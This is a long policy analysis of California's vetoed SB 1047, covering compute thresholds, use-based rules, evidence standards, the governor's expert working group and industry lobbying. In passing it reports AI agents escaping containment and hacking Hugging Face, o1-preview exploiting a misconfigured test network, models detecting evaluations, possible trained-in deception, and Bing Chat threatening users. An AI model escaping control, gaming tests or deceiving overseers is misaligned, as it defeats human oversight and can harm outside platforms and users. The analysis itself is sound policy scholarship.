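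Newsom was right that the thresholds left a gap. In 2025, the Arc Institute, a research organisation in Palo Alto, and its partners announced Evo 2, a model with 40 billion parameters trained on 9.3 trillion units of genetic code. The approximation used above gives about 2.2 × 10^24 operations, or roughly $3 million at $2 per chip-hour. As a safety precaution, its developers left viruses that infect animals and plants out of the training data. Also in 2025, King and colleagues used Evo models to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and some of the viruses worked in the laboratory (*Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models*).

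These viruses are harmless to people, and turning a design into a weapon would take skill and equipment that a model does not supply. The example still supports Newsom's claim that small, specialised models "may emerge" as dangerous, but not the stronger possibility he raised, that they would be "even more dangerous" than the largest general models.

The incidents that alarmed California officials in 2026 involved general-purpose AI. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, had broken out of containment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. When Newsom's administration proposed stricter rules that November, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) cited dozens of recent cases in which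 models had escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms.

So far, Newsom has been right that dangerous models could fall below the thresholds, but mostly wrong about which ones. The Claude models that Kaplan described are not specialised, nor are they small by ordinary standards. At the prices used above, a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations costs $125 million, which is more than the bill's dollar minimum. The bill would not have covered it only because it fell below the compute threshold.

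A legislator worried about specialised biological models could add a lower threshold for models trained on biological data, as Biden did, but that would not address general-purpose models that large companies train more efficiently.

### Could a better trigger have saved the bill?

Regulators can revise some thresholds without new legislation. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) cited the EU, where the European Commission can change the number of operations, or add other criteria, without full parliamentary approval. SB 1047 would have given California's Government Operations Agency a similar power from 2027, but only over the compute threshold, not the $100 million cost threshold. If the agency had lowered the compute threshold to 10^25 operations, a model trained with less than about 7.2 × 10^25 would still have been exempt, because that is how many operations $100 million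 buys at $2 per chip-hour. The agency could therefore have raised the effective threshold freely but lowered it only slightly.

Legislators could have fixed this by letting the agency reduce the dollar minimum as well. They would then have needed another way to protect small firms, perhaps by exempting companies below a certain size.

Hooker proposed adjusting the threshold each year to cover a fixed percentage of new models, ranked by their properties, and adding a risk index that combines several measures. The yearly adjustment would keep up with the technology without anyone having to forecast it. But a ranking covers each year's top models even if they are all harmless, and it can exempt a dangerous model because others rank higher. Heim and Koessler noted that a threshold may need to fall as methods improve, or rise if regulators learn that the models it covers pose little risk.

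A threshold based on the developer's revenue or research spending would have covered Anthropic's cheaper models without burdening start-ups. But it would have missed a small company or university with a dangerous biological model, and lawmakers would have had to stop large companies from moving their work into small subsidiaries. SB 53, the bill's successor, applies its heavier duties to developers that meet both a compute threshold and a revenue test.

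A trigger based on what a model can do comes closest to what Newsom seemed to want. But requiring every developer to run tests would burden small firms, and requiring only some to do so would take another trigger to select them. Tests of a finished model also come too late to protect it during training. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* rejected evaluations as the main threshold because they cannot account for every risk an advanced system might pose.

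In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested that AI companies agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Loss lies between compute and capability, one step closer to risk than compute in Heim and Koessler's chain of reasoning, and it reflects improvements in method that a count of operations does not capture. But Kaplan pointed out that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches models to solve scientific problems and write code. Two models with the same loss could therefore differ greatly in what they can do.

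The table compares the main options on the problems that SB 1047's thresholds raised.

| Trigger | Known before training? | General model trained cheaply | Small biological model | Small firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047's compute and cost tests | Yes | Missed | Missed | Largely spared |
| Compute threshold that regulators can lower freely | Yes | Covered if they act in time | Needs its own lower threshold | More covered as the threshold falls |
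| Developer's revenue or spending | Yes | Covered if the developer is large | Missed if the developer is small | Spared |
| Tested capability | No | Covered if the tests work | Covered if the tests work | Must pay for tests |

A combination of triggers could solve most of these problems, though no single trigger solves them all. A law could cover large developers' general-purpose models, set a much lower compute threshold for models trained on biological data, and use test results to decide which models need the strictest safeguards. Legislators could have added all of this to SB 1047 without removing its safety duties.

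Newsom could have signed the bill and asked the legislature to amend it the following year. He had done this with another of Wiener's bills, SB 253, which requires large companies to disclose their greenhouse gas emissions. When he signed it in October 2023, he warned that its deadlines were probably infeasible and asked for changes. The legislature responded with SB 219, which Newsom signed on 27 September 2024, two days before he vetoed SB 1047.

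Legislators also had time to fix the thresholds. In mid-2024 no model in use had passed 10^26 operations, and the bill's audits would not have begun until 2026. A follow-up bill might have failed, leaving Newsom with a law he considered badly designed. But with the thresholds unchanged, the law would probably have covered too few models, which is a weak reason to prefer a veto that left all of them uncovered. Changing the thresholds, however, would not have answered his complaint that the bill ignored how models were used.

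## Would rules based on use have covered the dangers better?

Rules based on use would have covered some dangers better. They regulate particular applications of AI, so their duties fall largely on whoever applies it, while model-based rules such as SB 1047 put duties on whoever develops the model. A bank's loan software can treat people unfairly even if it took little computing power to build, and a use-based rule would cover it. But for the weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous crimes that SB 1047 was meant to prevent, use-based rules would mostly have applied too late or to people who were already ignoring the law.

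### One model, three uses

Suppose a company trains a model large enough to fall under SB 1047 and sells access to it. A shop uses the model to answer customers' questions, an employer uses it to screen job applicants, and a hacker asks it for help shutting down a power grid.

HB 1709, a bill Texas legislators considered until March 2025, shows what a use-based rule might require. According to Ball and Ramakrishnan's *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), developers, distributors and business users of AI would have had to write risk management plans and impact assessments. The requirement would have applied wherever a system's decisions could materially affect a consumer's access to jobs or to services such as banking and healthcare.

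| Use of the model | SB 1047 | HB 1709 |
|---|---|---|
| Answering customers' questions | No duty on the shop | Usually none, unless the answers affect access to a service such as credit |
| Screening job applicants | No duty on the employer | Employer, distributor and developer write plans and assessments |
| Planning an attack on a power grid | Developer tests for the danger before release and takes reasonable care to prevent it | No duty aimed at the attack; criminal law punishes the hacker |

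SB 1047 would not have stopped an employer from screening applicants with a biased model, because discrimination was not one of the bill's critical harms. Under HB 1709, a hacker could have gotten access to a model without anyone having had to find out whether it could help attack a power grid.

### Did the bill regulate "basic functions"?

Newsom's complaint about basic functions does not apply to the shop in the example, because the shop would have had no duties under the bill. The bill's first duties applied before training, when a model has no uses. A company that trained a covered model only to answer its own customers would have had all of a developer's duties, so the complaint is valid there. But few companies would spend more than $100 million to train a model just for customer service.

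The duties would also have demanded more of some developers than of others. SB 1047 would have required cybersecurity protections "appropriate in light of the risks associated with the covered model" and allowed tests to take safeguards into account. A developer that offered its model only through a narrow customer-service product could have shown reasonable care more easily than one that published the model's weights, though both would have had to pay for audits.

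The bill also partly accounted for what other people might build. It required a developer's tests to assess later modifications, including giving the model new tools and combining it with other software. The more serious objection is that the developer had to predict these modifications and perhaps could not.

### Why the setting matters

The journalist Timothy B. Lee developed this objection the day after the veto, in Understanding AI's *Governor Newsom vetoed California's most controversial AI safety bill* (2024). Lee imagined a legislator in 1984 who worries that terrorists will use computer chips to detonate bombs, and requires chip makers to certify that they have taken reasonable care to prevent such harms. The law would make little sense, because a chip's dangers depend on the device that contains it. The same image sensor can go into a phone or a hidden camera in a locker room.

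Lee argued that companies combine AI models with other components to make products such as chatbots, diagnostic tools and self-driving cars, and that to judge whether a product is safe, a regulator needs to know whether it can act in the physical world, who will use it, and whether a person checks its decisions. Lee therefore wanted to regulate finished systems. This is close to regulating uses, but it could also put duties on the company that makes the product.

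Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, had made a similar argument six months earlier in *AI safety is not a model property*, published in AI as Normal Technology. Their main example was phishing, in which a criminal emails someone a link to a malicious website. The email itself may look like any message about an urgent deadline, and the model that writes it is not shown the website, so it cannot distinguish the criminal's request from an honest one. A developer could prevent this misuse only by making the model refuse to write emails. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that the main defences should be outside the model, in tools such as email scanners and lists of blocked sites.

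The argument is also persuasive for the small systems that already handle medical records and electrical grids, or help decide loan applications and insurance claims.

Legal scholarship adds a reason to doubt that one rule could suit every use of a general model. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) argued that a model's many applications share technical features, such as the compute used in training, but no regulatory goal, so rules for the model tend to be "broad in scope, but shallow in substance". *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gave the example of a bank whose use of a model creates different risks in Frankfurt and in London, risks that the model's developer probably cannot predict. A commentary in Fortune (2026) argued that testing before release has the same limit, because nobody can test how a system will use a tool that does not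 exist yet.

These are good reasons to doubt that a developer can foresee how a model might affect borrowers or patients. They are weaker for SB 1047's short list of extreme harms. A developer can test whether its model can help someone make a biological weapon without knowing which bank will use it.

On biological weapons, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that information about making pathogens was already on the internet, that the hard part was the laboratory work, and that most questions a terrorist asked would be about ordinary biology. SB 1047 partly reflected this by excluding harm from information that people could reasonably find elsewhere. Narayanan and Kapoor also wanted experts to test the most advanced models for early warning of new dangers, such as the ability to automate a whole cyberattack. They preferred outside testers because a developer has little incentive to discover a misuse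 it can't prevent. Their position is a criticism of who would have run SB 1047's tests, but it supports testing the models.

Automation also weakens the phishing example. A model that writes one email lacks the context to recognise a crime, but an AI agent that researches the victim, sends the email, takes over the account and copies the files has most of that context.

### The law of hammers

Another argument for regulating use is that the law already does it. Matt Perault of a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in technology companies, compared AI to a hammer in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* (2025). Perault wrote that the law punishes people who attack others with hammers but has no separate regime for how companies make hammers. He recommended enforcing existing laws on fraud, civil rights and consumer protection, and training prosecutors to apply them to AI. The firm had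 a financial interest in lighter rules for developers, though others without that interest made similar arguments.

Some opponents of regulating models wanted new rules for risky uses. In April 2024, five months before the veto, the AI researcher Jeremy Howard proposed regulating AI in "healthcare, criminal justice, and critical infrastructure" (quoted in Willison, 2024). Newsom's reference to high-risk environments resembles Howard's proposal much more than Perault's.

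Punishing misuse works best when the offender fears punishment and the victims can be compensated, as when a company repays customers it cheated. But a terrorist who causes mass casualties cannot compensate anyone, may not expect to survive, and may live in a country that will not extradite suspects. This is why governments also restrict who can obtain explosives and plutonium, although using them for murder is already a crime.

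### What a use-based rule would miss

Zvi Mowshowitz, the blogger who writes as thezvi, argued that regulating uses "does not work" for catastrophic risks. He gave three main reasons:

- once a capable general model is public, people can quickly put it to any use;
- rival states, hackers and terrorists will ignore rules about what they may do with it;
- only the developer can prevent the harm in advance without massive intrusion into everyone else's affairs.

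Lee's chip analogy does not answer the first reason, because a chip does not come with the expertise to use it, whereas a capable model might provide both the tool and the knowledge. A commenter on Understanding AI wrote that regulating finished systems is enough if AI will never be more dangerous than computer chips, but that regulators should treat models more like fissile material if AI might be as dangerous as nuclear weapons. The choice between the two kinds of rule therefore depends partly on how dangerous a model can be before anyone builds a product with it.

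The second reason is strongest for open-weight models, which users can run on their own computers. An article in Tech Policy Press noted that licence terms are meaningless against sophisticated attackers who already operate outside the law, and a statute restricting use has the same weakness. But Lee pointed out that SB 1047 also had a serious drawback for these models. Anyone can retrain an open model to remove its safeguards, so a company such as Meta might have decided that releasing large models openly was too great a legal risk.

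Mowshowitz's third reason is partly right. Before release, only the developer can hold a model back, and others can test it only if the developer gives them access. After release, a company that runs the model for customers can watch for suspicious patterns across hundreds of requests. AI as Normal Technology proposed requiring every company that hosts a model to monitor and report misuse. Such a rule would help against the hacker in the example, unless the hacker had downloaded the weights.

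An AI system can also be dangerous without being misused. Ball and Ramakrishnan argued that a model may develop a tendency to deceive people during training, and that its users will usually be unable to detect it. If an AI system might defraud its own users, it makes little sense to put the main safety duty on them. A rule for hospitals, banks or employers also would not have applied to the models that escaped from testing environments in 2026, because no such organisation was using them.

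### The burden on ordinary firms

Dean Ball, who opposed SB 1047, argued that use-based rules could also cost more. Ball thought Newsom was "wise" to veto the bill, but much of Hyperdimensional's *What Comes After SB 1047?* warns against the approach Newsom seemed to prefer. Ball argued that "high stakes" is hard to define. American policymakers already count casinos and ballparks as critical infrastructure, so a rule for critical uses could cover much of the economy. Ball also complained that an executive order from Newsom required companies seeking state contracts to document all their uses of generative AI.

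In their later paper, Ball and Ramakrishnan gave a more detailed example. HB 1709 defined "decision" so broadly that the term could include the small choices leading to a final one. An employer that advertised a job on social media might have needed an impact assessment because an algorithm decided who saw the advertisement. So might an employer that used a language model to draft the job description. Ball and Ramakrishnan described the employer in their example as a small business, but by their own account the bill's duties applied to companies that the federal Small Business Administration did not classify as small, so the example fits a medium-sized company better.

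Even so, they estimated that only five to ten American companies were developing frontier models, while almost every sizeable company hires people. Lee agreed that rules for systems could be stricter and more burdensome than SB 1047, but thought they would at least lead to clearer debates, for example about whether hiring software discriminates.

Newsom's own criteria have the same problem because they included the use of sensitive data. A shop's chatbot that looks up customers' addresses and payment details might qualify, even though customer service is the standard example of a basic function. A legislature could avoid this with narrow definitions, but Newsom did not suggest any.

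### What Newsom signed in September 2024

Newsom defended the veto by pointing to the AI bills he had signed that month, which he described as regulating "specific, known risks". His office put the number of bills at 17, but its list has 18.

| Subject | Bills | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual images and child abuse material | AB 1831, SB 926, SB 981, SB 1381 | Extended criminal law to AI-generated images and required social media platforms to provide a way to report and remove them |
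| Elections | AB 2355, AB 2655, AB 2839 | Required disclosure in political advertisements and restricted deceptive election content |
| Performers | AB 1836, AB 2602 | Restricted digital copies of people's voices and likenesses |
| Healthcare | AB 3030, SB 1120 | Required disclosure of AI-written messages to patients and limited insurers' use of AI in coverage decisions |
| Privacy and definitions | AB 1008, AB 2885 | Clarified that privacy law covers personal information in AI systems and defined AI |
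| Schools | AB 2876, SB 1288 | Added AI literacy to curriculum planning and created a working group |
| Developers' disclosures | AB 2013, SB 942 | Required information about training data and tools for identifying AI-generated content |
| State government | SB 896 | Required labels on AI-written messages to the public and a study of threats to infrastructure |

Most of these 18 bills regulated uses of AI, but few covered the high-risk settings Newsom mentioned in his veto message. SB 1120 came closest. It required insurers' AI tools to account for a patient's individual circumstances and barred them from replacing a healthcare provider's judgement. None of the bills set standards for AI in hiring, lending or the operation of power grids.

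Like AB 2013, the training-data law, SB 942 regulated developers regardless of what customers did with their systems. It covered generative AI systems with more than a million monthly users and set fines of up to $5,000 per violation, according to the law firm Linklaters. Newsom could have raised his objection about basic functions against either bill. Their duties were much lighter than SB 1047's, which suggests that he was concerned about how much a developer had to do as well as where the law placed the duty.

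SB 896 was the only one of the 18 to address mass casualties. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 896* (2024) listed bioterrorism and cyberattacks among its reasons for "proactive guardrails", but required the infrastructure study only "as appropriate". The Office of Emergency Services would report to the governor and send legislators a summary each year. In *SB 896 Signing Message*, Newsom (2024) wrote that the office had been working with frontier AI companies to study risks to energy infrastructure, and told it to study water next, then communications. This work might help a utility defend itself, but it would not stop a company from releasing a dangerous model.

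### Could California have had both?

Rules on models and rules on uses can work together. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, distinguished the "upstream" safety of a frontier model, such as whether it can evade human control, from the "downstream" safety of a system in its setting, such as a self-driving car on a particular kind of road. Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the product or its setting, and that choosing between them takes judgement.

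The European Union's AI Act combines rules based on use with rules for the models themselves. It requires developers of high-risk systems to follow safety procedures before anyone uses those systems, and requires developers of general-purpose models to document their training and testing. Developers must also give information to companies that adapt their models, so that the companies that know how a model will be used can learn something about the model itself. The resulting law is long and complicated, and both Ball and Mowshowitz used it as a warning.

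Some risks don't fit well under rules about either models or uses. Ball and Ramakrishnan gave the example of a foreign government stealing a powerful training method that a developer failed to protect, which involves no malfunctioning model or misuse by a customer. They proposed regulating companies, for example those that spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development, while leaving some role for rules about models and uses. Ball had welcomed the veto, but less than a year later he argued that rules for frontier AI should apply mainly to its largest developers. By 2026, three states had passed laws requiring frontier safety frameworks, according to *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* by the advocacy group ARI.

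Newsom could have signed SB 1047 in September 2024 and still supported rules based on use. The bill stated that its duties were "cumulative" with those under other laws, so it would have left every use-based bill he signed that month in force. If he thought California also needed rules for AI in hiring, lending or power grids, he could have asked the legislature for them in a separate bill.

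## What evidence did Newsom ask for, and what did his experts report?

Newsom never specified what evidence would have justified SB 1047, and the experts he appointed did not produce the forecast suggested by his phrase "empirical trajectory analysis". In their final report, published in June 2025, they agreed with him that computing power alone was a poor way to decide which developers a law covers. But they also advised lawmakers to act on some risks before anyone had observed the harm, and favoured several measures in the vetoed bill.

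### What could have met the demand?

Taken literally, an empirical trajectory analysis would measure what successive AI models can do and estimate when a later one will become dangerous. For biological weapons, researchers might give each new model the same laboratory problems and compare its scores with those of human experts. Legislators could use the results to estimate how much time they had to act. To decide whether to require audits or how high to set penalties, they would also need to consider what the rules would cost and how much risk the public will accept.

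Newsom wrote that the state should not wait for a real disaster, so the evidence he wanted must have been tests and forecasts. But SB 1047 targeted models larger than any the public was known to be using, so evidence about them had to be extrapolated from smaller models.

Legislators can avoid this problem by passing a rule that takes effect only when certain evidence appears. In late 2024 Transformer recommended such "if-then commitments" in response to the calls for evidence-based policy. For example, if a model could replace an expert adviser on biological weapons, its developer would have to make the model very hard for terrorists to steal and prevent determined users from extracting the advice. People who doubt that such a model will ever exist can accept the rule, because developers only have to plan and test until one does.

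According to Transformer, SB 1047 already worked this way because it made companies write their own commitments and keep them. That is mostly right, since the bill barred the release only of models that remained too risky. However, duties such as the annual audits applied regardless of test results.

Waiting also carries a risk. Transformer warned that if legislators did nothing until a model became dangerous, they might then need another 24 months to pass a law. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, the final report of Newsom's experts, put the growth in leading models' training compute at about fourfold a year. At that rate, the newest models would be trained with 16 times as much compute by the time the law passed.

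### What was known in September 2024

The interim International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, published in May 2024, was the closest thing to an expert consensus. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, chaired the international group that wrote it. The group found no clear evidence that existing models made dangerous pathogens easier to obtain than the internet already did. Its members disagreed about whether AI would advance slowly, rapidly or extremely rapidly.

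Two experiments published that January had given similar results. The research organisation RAND asked teams to plan a biological attack, some using a language model and the internet and others using only the internet. It found no statistically significant difference in how workable the plans were. OpenAI gave comparable tasks to 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Participants who used GPT-4 scored slightly higher on accuracy, but the difference was not statistically significant either. Small trials can miss a real effect, and both experiments used models that were at least several months old.

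Other tests were less reassuring. In May the British government's AI Safety Institute reported that some models answered chemistry and biology questions about as well as people with doctoral training. Several could solve hacking exercises meant for secondary-school students, though they struggled with university-level ones. The institute also used simple techniques to get past the safeguards of every model it tested.

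The most relevant new evidence came while the bill was on Newsom's desk. On 12 September OpenAI released o1-preview and rated it a "medium" risk for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, after rating its previous leading model "low". OpenAI found that o1-preview could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat but could not make up for a beginner's lack of laboratory skills. In one hacking test, a fault kept the target computer from starting. The model found a misconfigured system on the test network, used it to start the target and retrieved the answer.

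No test had shown that an existing model could help an amateur cause mass casualties. But the tests were detecting progress towards that ability, which is a good reason to require more testing. The results gave much less support for the 10^26 threshold or for any particular penalty.

### Should lawmakers wait for better evidence?

Five days before the veto, 17 researchers, including Fei-Fei Li, published the best-known case for waiting, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024). They argued that "highly committal policy" should meet a high standard of evidence, because a major law passed without a clear understanding of the risks might do more harm than good. They wanted researchers to measure "marginal risk", the danger that AI adds to what people can already do with tools such as search engines. They also wrote that "no solid evidence" supported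 the compute thresholds in Biden's executive order and the EU's AI Act.

Bommasani and colleagues thought much more powerful and risky models were likely in the near future, and wanted an early warning system that combined laboratory tests with reports of real misuse. They also proposed a "blueprint" that would match possible developments, such as a new dangerous ability, to policy responses. This is close to an if-then commitment, except that they wanted researchers and policymakers to agree on the responses first and gave no date for doing so.

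Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell answered such arguments in February 2025 in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, which quoted Newsom's veto message as an example. They argued that the available evidence is biased. Companies know the most about their models and choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing Chat began threatening users in 2023, for instance, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on its causes. Companies also have a reason not to record dangers they discover, because the records could be used against them in court. A technology can also look safe until it fails, as the space shuttle Challenger did for nine launches.

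They therefore distinguished two kinds of regulation. "Substantive" rules limit what developers may do with their systems, while "process" rules govern how they do it, for example by requiring them to assess and document risks. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell accepted that poor evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, though not always a decisive one. They did not accept it as a reason to postpone process rules, because such rules produce the missing evidence.

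*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* listed 15 process measures that governments could adopt immediately. SB 1047 would have covered at least eight of them: internal risk assessments, plans to reduce risks, security measures, shutdown procedures, publication of redacted documents, comparison of developers' practices in court, whistleblower protections and incident reports. Newsom's demand for evidence was a reasonable objection to the bill's bar on release, which was a substantive rule rather than a process measure, but it was a weak objection to most of the bill.

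The comparison with tobacco is less convincing. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell gave readers three unlabelled passages and asked them to guess which came from a doctor's 1965 testimony on smoking, which from a 1990 argument against climate action, and which from the letter that Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress sent Newsom. The wording is similar, but the evidence on smoking was much stronger. By 1965 large studies had linked smoking to lung cancer and the US Surgeon General had endorsed the finding, whereas nobody had comparable evidence of AI catastrophes in 2024.

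Their complaint about vague standards is harder to answer. Bommasani and colleagues had proposed four milestones, beginning with a classification of AI risks, but did not explain how to tell when researchers had reached them. According to *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, at least one such classification already existed. Newsom's message also did not define sufficient evidence, and without a definition, opponents of a law can always ask for more.

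The two groups agreed on more than their papers' titles suggest. Both wanted companies to disclose more, test their models for dangerous abilities and report incidents, and both saw value in a government register of the most capable models. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell thanked Rishi Bommasani and Dawn Song, who led the opposing article, for discussing the subject with them. The two groups still disagreed about how much proof the state needs before it restricts a model's release.

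### The working group's task

On the day of the veto, Newsom asked Li, Mariano-Florentino (Tino) Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes to lead the work. In December their group, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, published an *Update from the Co-Leads* (2024). The group planned to review existing research on what frontier models could do and what risks they posed, without running new experiments, and then to advise both the governor and the legislature.

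The group released a draft on 18 March 2025. The Office of the Governor of California's *California strengthens its position as the global AI leader* (2025) presented it as an "empirical, science-based analysis" of frontier models, while SiliconANGLE's *Report co-authored by Fei-Fei Li stresses need for AI regulations* (2025) emphasised the draft's point that lawmakers should anticipate risks nobody had yet conceived. More than 60 people and organisations commented on the draft, with academia, business and civil society each supplying at least a quarter of the comments.

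In the final version, released on 17 June, the group added new evidence of danger and strengthened its criticism of thresholds based only on compute. It took no position on any particular bill. Some commenters had asked for rules for specific applications, but the group treated these as outside its scope, so it did not test Newsom's view that regulating uses would protect the public better.

### Did the experts produce a trajectory?

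*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* came closest to a trajectory analysis in a short account of what had changed since the veto. Most of its evidence came from AI companies' own tests:

- In February 2025 OpenAI reported medium risk for weapons, cybersecurity and the ability of models to act without human oversight.
- In April OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats.
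- In May Anthropic reported that it had added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them.
- Google found that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached its early warning level for help with serious cyberattacks.

On one virology test, OpenAI's o3 model had also outperformed 94 per cent of expert virologists.

In September 2024, OpenAI thought its best model could help experts plan a biological threat. Seven months later, it thought its models were close to being able to help beginners. In July 2025, a month after the working group finished, OpenAI began treating its ChatGPT agent as able to help beginners, as a precaution.

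But the group did not turn the results into a forecast, so Newsom got no prediction precise enough to determine when a law should take effect. The group noted that some experts thought the most serious risks were decades away, while others expected harm on a societal scale within months. It also reported that models can often detect when someone is testing them, so the tests might understate the danger.

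### What the group recommended

The table compares the group's advice with SB 1047.

| Subject | Working group's advice | SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Developers publish more about risks, safeguards, security and tests | Developers publish redacted safety protocols and audit reports |
| Outside testing | Independent researchers look for dangers, with legal protection | Auditors check each year that developers comply |
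| Whistleblowers | Consider protecting people who report risks even if nobody has broken the law | Protected such reports, including those from contractors |
| Incident reporting | Mandatory for developers, voluntary for users | Mandatory for developers within 72 hours |
| Thresholds | Do not rely on compute alone; be ready to change the measure itself | Compute and cost; the state could change only the compute figure |
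| Harm nobody has observed | Act on tests, simulations and historical experience too | Imposed duties before any catastrophe |

On the first four subjects, the group's advice mostly favours the bill. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* cited a 2024 index in which 14 major developers averaged 31 per cent for transparency about how they reduced risks. It noted that SB 1047 had partly aimed to make such practices public. The group also wanted outsiders to verify what AI companies disclosed, an approach it called "trust but verify", because the tobacco industry had hidden and disputed its own findings.

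The audits in SB 1047 would have met only part of that aim. An auditor would have checked whether a company was following the law and its own protocol, but the group wanted many independent researchers to look for dangers the company had missed. Many companies' terms of service forbade such research, so the group recommended a "safe harbour" to protect good-faith researchers from bans and lawsuits. Some commenters objected that the field had few accepted testing standards, which would have been a problem for any law that relied on outside testers.

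The group recommended that incident reporting start with a narrow list of harms and expand as the state learned more, because a broad definition can bury important reports among trivial ones. SB 1047's definition was fairly narrow, covering only incidents that increased the risk of critical harm. But the bill offered no system for ordinary users to report problems, and the group thought developers alone would miss too much.

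The group largely agreed with Newsom about thresholds. It classed both compute and the dollar cost of training as "cost-level" measures and advised against using such measures alone. The criticism therefore applied to SB 1047, which combined the two, although the group described the bill's threshold as $100 million and left out the 10^26 operations. It considered tests of dangerous abilities and measures of a model's actual impact more promising, but admitted that neither was ready. It also warned against setting thresholds by ordinary measures of company size, because small firms can build influential models, as the Chinese company DeepSeek had shown.

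Like Heim and Koessler, the group still accepted compute as an initial filter, so its advice supports improving SB 1047's threshold at least as much as it supports the veto.

The group's discussion of evidence is the hardest part of its report to reconcile with Newsom's objection. The group wrote that researchers need not watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would cause extensive harm. It gave the early internet as an example of the harm delay can cause. Experts were warning about weak security in the 1970s, but the network's designers did little about it. In 1988 a student's experimental program spread out of control and compromised 5 to 10 per cent of all connected machines within a day. By the time the internet became commercial, its basic flaws were very difficult to remove.

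By that standard, SB 1047's drafters had evidence for acting in researchers' warnings, early test results and the history of other technologies. They did not have evidence for every detail, and the group did not claim otherwise. It made no recommendation on the bill's most disputed provisions, which were the kill switch, civil penalties for AI developers and the bar on releasing dangerous models.

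Newsom welcomed the final version of the experts' report in *As Trump moves to decimate state AI laws* (Office of the Governor of California, 2025), where he thanked them and promised "smart and effective policymaking" but did not say which recommendations he accepted. Senator Wiener later used several of the recommendations in SB 53, according to *What They Are Saying* (Office of Senator Scott Wiener).

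### Were the experts independent?

The group described its work as scholarship that did not represent the positions of its members' institutions. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* identifies Li only with Stanford and includes no statement of members' commercial interests, a real omission in a document meant to guide the regulation of an industry.

Li had founded World Labs, an AI start-up worth more than $1 billion. Lovely pointed out in *With Newsom's Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy* that one of its backers was Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), which had campaigned against SB 1047. Neither Li's article attacking the bill nor the politicians who cited it had mentioned the connection. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* made a similar complaint about *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, finding that five of its 17 authors, including Li, had not disclosed ties to companies.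 In October 2024 those authors added a note saying that some of them had unlisted affiliations, without naming the companies.

Cuéllar took his best-known industry role, at Anthropic, after the working group had finished. Anthropic (2026) announced on 21 January 2026 that he had joined its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to help the company pursue its public mission. He then left the trust to become Anthropic's first Chief Global Affairs Officer, as Dastin reported on 4 August 2026 in *Anthropic names global affairs chief to tackle AI policy*, more than a year after the group finished. No public evidence suggests that he was discussing a job with Anthropic while he led the group. However, by July 2025, the month after it finished, he was on the board of another AI company, Inflection AI.

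These ties are a reason for some caution about the group's silence on penalties and release restrictions, both of which would have been costly for AI companies. But they do not explain its main conclusions, since the group recommended more disclosure, more outside scrutiny and earlier action than the industry's strongest opponents of regulation wanted, even though Li, who helped lead it, had opposed SB 1047. Its outside reviewers included Bengio and the law professor Lawrence Lessig, who had both supported the bill, and Arvind Narayanan, who was sceptical of regulating models.

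### What happened to the federal institute?

Newsom's message had also relied on the US AI Safety Institute, which was a reasonable source of expertise at the time of the veto. In July 2024 the institute had published draft guidance on preventing the misuse of powerful models, and in August it had reached agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models.

But the institute's future was already uncertain. The Biden administration had created it, and no law required later presidents to keep it. The Republican platform of July 2024 promised to repeal Biden's executive order on AI, and President Trump did so on his first day back in office, in January 2025. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* warned the next month that the institute might close.

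In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the U.S. AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and kept it within the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The centre would still test models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, but the department also told it to oppose burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. Its agreements with companies were voluntary, whereas SB 1047 would have required developers to test covered models whatever the federal government did.

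## Who pressed Newsom, and what did he say before the veto?

Technology companies, investors and senior Democrats urged Newsom to veto SB 1047, while actors, unions, AI researchers and Elon Musk urged him to sign it. The main accounts of the campaign document many contacts and some of the money, but they do not identify a call, letter or donation that decided the outcome. Newsom discussed the bill in public twelve days before the veto, and the concerns he raised then only partly match those in his veto message. He worried about open-source developers, whom he did not mention in the message, and news reports of the talk do not mention the size thresholds that became his first objection.

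### The campaign for a veto

Organised opposition grew after the Senate passed the bill on 21 May. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) was the most vocal opponent in this group. On 19 June, *What You Need to Know About SB 1047* (Midha, 2024) told the firm's readers that the bill would make developers legally liable for what other people did with their models. The firm also launched a website with a form letter for Californians to send to their representatives, according to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*.

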